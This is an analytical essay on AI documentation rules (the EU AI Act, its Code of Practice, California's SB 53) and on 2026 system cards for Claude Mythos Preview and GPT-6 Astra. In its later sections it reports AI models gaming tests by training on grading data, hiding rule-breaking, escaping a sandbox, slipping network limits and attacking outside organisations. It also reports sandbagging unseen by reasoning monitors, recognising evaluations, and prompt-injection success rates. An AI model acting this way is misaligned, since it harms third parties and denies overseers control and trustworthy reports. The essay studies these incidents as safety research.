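A signatory also has to justify its decision to release the model. It must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, what conditions could invalidate its reasoning and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It must update the report if, for example, one of those conditions occurs.

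Signatories must describe how they prompted and scored the model in each evaluation, compare its risks with and without safeguards, and describe their plans for developing it over the next six months. For the second section of Annex XI, which applies only to models with systemic risk, they must keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years in case the AI Office asks for them.

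The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model, unless the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The evaluators must be financially independent of the company and outside its control, and they decide whether to publish their findings. A company that uses no outside evaluators must justify this in its Model Report.

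The voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 set no such deadline. This one depends on when a company first makes a model available in the EU, so Google's argument in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was only a preview would probably carry little weight. But the public may not notice any improvement, because signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial details. They don't have to publish a summary if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one that meets the Code's criteria.

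### Robustness as a requirement for high-risk systems

The AI Act classes many of the AI systems that affect people most directly, such as software that screens job applicants, as high-risk. These systems are not general-purpose models, and the Act sets requirements for the finished product. *Article 15* requires them to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

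Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance both to ordinary disturbances and to deliberate attacks, but European law deals with these separately. One paragraph of Article 15 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a provider might guard against with backup systems. Another covers attacks, which it treats as a matter of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples (which researchers had reported in 2013), data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model poisoning (tampering with a ready-made component used in training) and attacks on confidential information.

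Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to state its robustness and cybersecurity there too. Buyers need both accuracy and robustness figures, because even the network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks was right only about half as often under attack as on ordinary pictures. But neither article specifies which attacks providers must test against, so a weak test could make a system look more robust than it is.

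"Appropriate" is also hard to turn into a test. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and companies that follow a European harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and the cybersecurity rules for general-purpose models. A good technical standard would help, but as Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2019, a useless defence can pass every item on a checklist if nobody designs an attack specifically for it.

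No company has to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 15*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

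### California's SB 53

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building SB 53*. Unlike the EU, California requires developers to publish their main safety document.

The law applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists what must be in the transparency report that a developer has to publish before or when it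 releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

Every frontier developer has to give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A short web page could contain all of this. Large developers must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk;
- the results of those assessments;
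- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- other steps they took to follow their own safety framework.

A developer that publishes this information in a system card or model card does not need a separate report, so companies can keep their existing formats. But SB 53 does not define these documents or set a standard for their other contents. A system card could therefore satisfy the law and still leave out much of what Mitchell and colleagues wanted.

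SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a hiring tool that rejects thousands of qualified women.

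SB 53 would have changed some of the disputes of 2025, provided the models were above its computing threshold. OpenAI had delayed the Deep Research system card, saying that the first release was limited. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to anyone outside the company, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI also argued, partly by comparing GPT-4.1 with other models, that it was not a frontier model. California's definition depends instead on the amount of computing used, which is clearer in principle, but outsiders often cannot check this because companies keep the figures secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

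Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. They can weaken the framework, but they must publish any material change and their justification for it within 30 days. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Honesty, which Mitchell and colleagues had left to the integrity of a card's writer, is now partly a legal duty.

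California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including failing to publish a compliant report or to follow its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is at most 0.2% of revenue per violation. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, and the law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### What survived from the model card

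The table shows where intended use, evaluation results and outside testing appear in the new documents, and what became of the separate results for each group that were central to the original model card.

| Field | Model card proposal | EU documentation form | EU Model Report | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Suitable and unsuitable uses | Either intended or restricted uses | Actual and expected use, and topics the model should refuse | Intended uses and general restrictions |
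| Evaluation results | Several measures, with their uncertainty | No field | All results relevant to systemic risks, with the methods | Summaries on catastrophic risk, from large developers |
| Outside testing | Recommended alongside the card | No field | Evaluators' reports, or reasons for having none | The extent of outside involvement, from large developers |
| Results by group | Required, with combinations of groups | No field | Not specifically required | Not required |

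Expectations for outside testing rose the most. Mitchell and colleagues treated audits as a useful addition to a model card, but signatories to the EU Code must explain why if they go without an audit. In California, a large developer can report that no outsiders took part in testing, as long as that is true.

Documentation still covered intended use almost everywhere, probably because it is easy to write down and rarely embarrasses the developer. It also still included evaluation results, but mainly for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. A bank choosing a model for customer service would learn little from these results about how often the model gives wrong answers.

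Disaggregated results largely disappeared from the rules for general-purpose models, although NTIA's 2024 description of a model card still included them. The EU form's question about bias covers how the company handled its training data, not whether the finished model works equally well for everyone. The Code lists non-discrimination among the examples signatories must draw on when identifying risks, and discriminatory bias among the possible sources of risk. But it does not require them to report error rates separately for women, older people or speakers of different languages.

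A general-purpose model has no single task, so its developer cannot measure every kind of error for every group. A company that turns the model into a hiring tool is better placed to do so. Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give performance figures for specific groups "when appropriate". But the company making the hiring tool may not know which groups the original developer tested, and Annex XII does not entitle it to a list.

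### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

SB 53 divided the AI industry. A California Assembly analysis, written before some groups had responded to late amendments, lists Anthropic and several labour, civil society and AI safety groups as supporters. Two business associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

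The paperwork need not be expensive. The recommended answer lengths in the EU form add up to about 3,000 words, and the safety chapter lets smaller companies give less detail in their Model Reports. Good tests cost much more, especially those that need biologists or security experts. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and left them out of the law.

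Duplication is a more convincing complaint. A company that sells the same model in Brussels and San Francisco may have to prepare an EU documentation form, a Model Report, a training summary and a Californian transparency report. Reuel and colleagues argue that new forms and checklists repeat work that developers already do for model and system cards, and that developers have rarely adopted such documentation. California sensibly addresses this by accepting existing cards. EU signatories can also refer in the Model Report to information they have already given the AI Office.

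The EU and California have made different compromises over secrecy. In the EU, officials can see almost everything about the risks of an advanced model, but the public may see only a summary or nothing. In California, the public gets a report, but the company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or the company's cybersecurity. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Normally every three months, large developers also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

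The EU's approach is better for examining dangerous details, such as how testers got past a safeguard against biological weapons, but it depends heavily on whether the AI Office has enough skilled people to question what companies send. More people can criticize a public report. Outside readers noticed, for example, that Google's six-page card left out biological tests, and nobody outside the AI Office could notice such an omission in a confidential report.

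Supporters of SB 53 see disclosure as a first step. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into public accountability and to gather evidence for later regulation. Others doubt that disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds that it aligns with them only partially or vaguely. NTIA's report cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who had called social media companies' transparency reports "transparency theater".

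The way developers already report tests gives some support to the worry about box-ticking. Reuel and colleagues compared developers' results with outside evaluators' results for the same models and benchmarks. The developers had supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, while the outside evaluators had supplied 16.6% of them. A large developer could still omit these settings under SB 53, because the law requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results. Signatories to the EU Code must describe their methods in much more detail, but only to the AI Office.

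## 2026: what the newest system cards show and leave out

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, which it had decided not to release to the public. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) put the card's length at 244 pages, about four times that of the GPT-4 card three years earlier.

| Part of the card | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
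| Introduction | 6 | Training, outside testing and the release decision |
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, and automation of AI research |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | Finding and exploiting flaws in software |
| Alignment | 91 | Whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends |
| Model welfare | 39 | Whether the model might have experiences that matter, including a psychiatrist's assessment |
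| General capabilities | 15 | Benchmark scores |
| Impressions | 20 | Outputs that staff found striking or amusing |
| Appendix | 26 | Refusals, child safety, bias and prompt injection |

Bias, a central concern of the original model card, takes up two pages of the appendix. Anthropic considered tests of ordinary conversation less relevant for a model with so few users.

Anthropic withheld the model mainly because of its skill at cyberattacks. It needed little human help to find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. An outside tester found that an early version was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert over ten hours. However, the network had no active defenders, and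 the model failed a second simulation, which was based on industrial equipment.

Anthropic said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was meant to guide such decisions, had not required it to withhold the model.

### From test results to a judgement

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the danger threshold for automating AI research. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, faster and faster.

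For earlier models, Anthropic had relied on a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them was presumably a long way from the threshold. Mythos Preview did too well for this argument to work. On one task, it made a program run 399 times faster, and Anthropic counts a 300-fold speed-up as 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic wrote that the model beat its thresholds for top human performance on every task, although its own table shows a score of 77% on a compiler task where the 40-hour mark is 90%. The model also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In one, it trained a forecasting program on the data used for grading. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the scores.

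Anthropic then measured the speed of progress by combining the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one index and comparing how fast the index rose before and after a chosen model. It rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast afterward, depending on the model chosen. Few benchmarks are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely on the index, so its position is quite uncertain.

A steeper curve does not reveal its cause. Anthropic gave four reasons for believing that AI had not doubled the pace of research:

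- The people behind the main advances said that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The curve reflects work done with earlier models, so it cannot show what Mythos Preview will contribute.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled.
- When Anthropic checked early claims that the model had made major discoveries, its contributions turned out to be smaller than staff had thought, or different in kind.

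Some arithmetic shows how much the productivity argument depends on one assumption. Suppose that progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to a power e. Anthropic estimated that staff would need a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40 instead of 4, to double the pace of progress:

$$40^{e} = 2 \;\Rightarrow\; e \approx 0.19, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3$$

On this assumption, the reported gain speeds up progress by about 30%. If e were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace of progress, and the model would be at the threshold.

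Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its employees, having surveyed staff for the Claude Opus 4.6 card in February. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had after its previous release, but it did not do so. That suspicion seems a poor reason to discount an inconvenient answer, though a survey of 18 employees is not strong evidence either way.

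In the end, Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for such decisions. The officer had talked to employees, observed their work and concluded that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic supported this with examples of the model's poor work. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and conceded that the basis for it was hard to show to outsiders.

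The judgement may well be right. In June, Anthropic reported that its next leading model, Mythos 5, was on the expected trend and well below the level of its engineers. But the most direct evidence about Mythos Preview came from interviews about research that Anthropic considered too sensitive to describe. Anthropic gave some outside reviewers more detail, but other readers have to rely on its account.

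Tests that a model has not yet mastered allow firmer conclusions because they can still detect a better model. In one Anthropic trial, biologists with no weapons experience each wrote a laboratory protocol with a model's help, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical errors each protocol contained. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have regarded an average below 1.8 as notable.

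Even with good measurements, somebody has to interpret the threshold. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapon, Anthropic's threshold is whether a model gives "significant help" to capable attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already meet this threshold if it is read very literally, because they make people more productive in general. It said it had not meant this and would probably revise the wording.

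### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company found that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It released Astra with additional safeguards and planned to limit access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, initially to a group of testers. Anthropic, by contrast, had withheld a model even though its policy did not require this. The decisions are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had five more months to prepare.

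| | Claude Mythos Preview, April | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected partners, for cyber defence | Broad, with limits on advanced cyber work |
| Major threshold finding | Automated AI research: not reached | Cybersecurity: Critical |
| Some of the outside testers | METR, Epoch AI, Andon Labs | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan |
| How the developer looked for test awareness | Signals inside the model as well as its text | What the model wrote in its reasoning |
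| A troubling result | Early versions occasionally hid that they had broken rules | The model's written reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour |

Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor this text for misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this result so prominently.

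But the result also weakens one of OpenAI's main claims, that Astra behaves better than Sol. OpenAI tested this by simulating Astra's use inside the company. It took 54,218 past coding tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both models write a new ending. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or above and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

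The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning. If Astra reveals less of its misbehaviour there, some of the improvement may only be better concealment. Concealment probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's tests suggest that monitors would notice many highly destructive actions even without reading the reasoning. Concealment is a bigger problem for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately poor research.

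### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave well only because it suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, even when it did not say so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz predicted that later models would recognise tests better and say so less often.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. Researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, then looked for descriptions such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation" just before the model replied. The results depend on what they counted:

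- The model showed awareness of a test in 7.6% of its turns, usually without writing about it.
- In about 29% of separate conversations, it showed some awareness that it did not express.
- In more than half of the full investigations, each of which could contain several conversations, it showed some unexpressed awareness. Some investigations ended with an open discussion of testing, which may have raised this figure.
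- In ordinary coding sessions with staff, it showed awareness in only about 0.3% of turns.

Anthropic thought that 29% was low enough for its tests to give a reasonably comprehensive picture. If a model misbehaves in 1% of test conversations, but never in the 29% where it suspects a test, its rate in the other 71% is 1% ÷ 0.71, or about 1.4%, which is only somewhat higher than the headline figure. However, Mythos Preview was especially likely to suspect a test in certain scenarios, such as when it faced being shut down or had a lot of freedom in a high-stakes situation. The tests may therefore be least informative about the situations that worry researchers most.

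Anthropic also weakened the internal signals associated with test awareness in an early version of the model. With these signals weakened, the model misbehaved somewhat more, mainly by cooperating with misuse, but still less than Opus 4.6. The experiment is useful because it does not rely on what the model writes. But the methods for detecting awareness are still rough, and the two that Anthropic used agreed only weakly.

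Apollo Research's tests of Astra show how much a model's awareness of being tested can weaken a good result. OpenAI reports that in one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the maximum, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either that Astra was aligned or that it was misaligned.

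Realistic tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious ratings than Sol. This filter would miss any awareness that did not appear in Astra's reasoning.

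### Developers mark most of their own work

Both cards mention outside testers, but the developers chose, ran and reported most of the tests. According to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), Mythos Preview led in 17 of 18 published comparisons, but all the figures came from Anthropic and had not been independently verified. Few outsiders could have repeated the tests, because few had access to the model.

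A test's difficulty matters as much as who runs it. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own prompt injection test. With a set of attacks from Gray Swan, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios. A reader who saw only OpenAI's internal test might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

Outsiders usually have less time and weaker access than the developer's staff. One of Anthropic's partners gave Mythos Preview an unpublished research problem, and the model found four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic called the result a lower bound because the testers had time for only a limited number of experiments. It did not name the partner in that part of the card.

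Developers also correct their cards after publication, sometimes in ways that affect the conclusions. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere. Anthropic published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) with the Mythos Preview card, and clarified three days later that its attacks on the monitoring system had covered only one key component. It also updated the Opus 4.6 card three times in February. Most journalists and customers probably read the first version of a card.

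### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main aim was to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

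According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally.

Anthropic had described similar behaviour in April. During training, Mythos Preview had sometimes got around network restrictions to reach the internet and find shortcuts to its assigned task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. In a separate test, researchers asked an early version to escape from a restricted computer. It succeeded, then published details of its method on public websites without being asked.

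The April card had also described the limits of Anthropic's tests. A small team examined Mythos Preview for 24 hours before Anthropic let staff use it widely, but they missed its most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic also had difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers in its automated tests. A careful reader could therefore have expected trouble of this general kind, though not that it would reach other organisations.

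The summary ratings gave much less warning. In its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described the overall alignment risk as low. On 24 July, six days before the disclosure, it wrote in the Opus 5 card that it had assessed Fable 5's risk as very low and that Opus 5 had no new concerning alignment properties. In September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from very low to low because the incidents had made the company less certain. Anthropic gave no number for either rating, so it is hard to tell how big the change was.

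The Opus 5 rating also shows a problem with judging a new model by comparison. If Anthropic had been too confident about Fable 5, it would be too confident about Opus 5 as well. The comparison was still reasonable and saved work, because Anthropic had found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes it as weaker at the most dangerous cyber and biological tasks, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it for them.

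The incidents also depended on how the developers had set up their tests, which a rating of the model does not cover. OpenAI later said, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards then on its commercial products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But developers often switch safeguards off during evaluations, so the tests can be more dangerous than the product.

OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluations, encrypted Astra's model files and monitored all of the model's tool use, with people on call to stop it. It also required new models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. Anthropic said in an August post that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps were prudent, but halting the external evaluations temporarily cut off one source of outside evidence.

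OpenAI also designed new tests based on what had happened:

| Behaviour in OpenAI's new tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted system outside its assigned task, during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Speculated about finding other agents, in similar problems | 43% | Under 4% |
| Engaged with an unofficial message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed improper instructions on the message board | 52% | 0% |

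The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from Astra. It simulated a hard hacking test with internet access, based on recent real cases. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the rules more explicitly forbade internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The Next Web later reported institute figures of 29.2% for a version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers and 6.3% for Sol, which reverses the two models' order in OpenAI's tests.

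The simulation may have affected these results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes noticed mistakes in them. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the tests are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But the institute pointed out that in real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond the limits set for them. The institute was still investigating when OpenAI published the card.

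### Evaluators, audits and safety cases

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Unlike an outside team with three days of access, such evaluators could have watched Mythos Preview during the weeks of internal use when its worst behaviour appeared. They could also inspect the test environments. But evaluators who rely on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it, so the arrangement needs to protect their funding and right to publish.

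*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues (January 2026), proposes independent audits with four levels of assurance. The levels range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks on the company, using methods designed to withstand deception. Readers could tell from the level how much an auditor had been able to see, which they can't tell from the phrase "external testing". An auditor with access to research records could, for example, check Anthropic's claim that people were responsible for its recent advances. The EU's Code of Practice already expects outside evaluation of the most advanced models, with some exceptions. However, an audit can't make a test informative once every new model passes it.

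A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used them. Anthropic's risk update for Mythos Preview has some of the same elements, including specific ways the model might cause harm. A safety case for a hacking evaluation would have needed to show that the agents could not reach outside systems, which somebody could have checked before July.

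Safety cases can also make weak evidence look strong. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The developer usually writes the argument and may leave out a claim that is awkward to defend. Safety cases are therefore most useful when an embedded evaluator or auditor can challenge them and ask for more evidence.

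### Evidence or publicity

A long system card can be useful to people who never finish it, because specialists can find problems and tell others. After reading Anthropic's cards, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's shorter one for GPT-5.5 "stingy". The Mythos Preview card includes material that a document written only to sell a model would probably omit: the staff survey, the failures of the 24-hour review and cases in which early versions hid their rule-breaking.

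Other readers suspected that the warning about the model's danger was publicity. Ars Technica called the card fascinating but took no position on whether the model was really too dangerous to release. *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026), a post on the personal blog kuber.studio, compared the announcement to OpenAI's 2019 decision to initially withhold the full GPT-2. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how capable it is, and most people cannot check the claim. The comparison has limits, because outside testers found that Mythos Preview could carry out attacks that no earlier model had completed.

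A long card can also hide important facts, such as the one in Anthropic's footnote about its scaling policy. Short summaries help, but the developer decides what goes into them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reduces the Astra card to seven points. It includes the Critical rating and the decline in monitorability, and it describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. It omits the UK institute's simulated attacks, Apollo's doubts about its own results and the model's awareness of being tested, all of which are in the full card.
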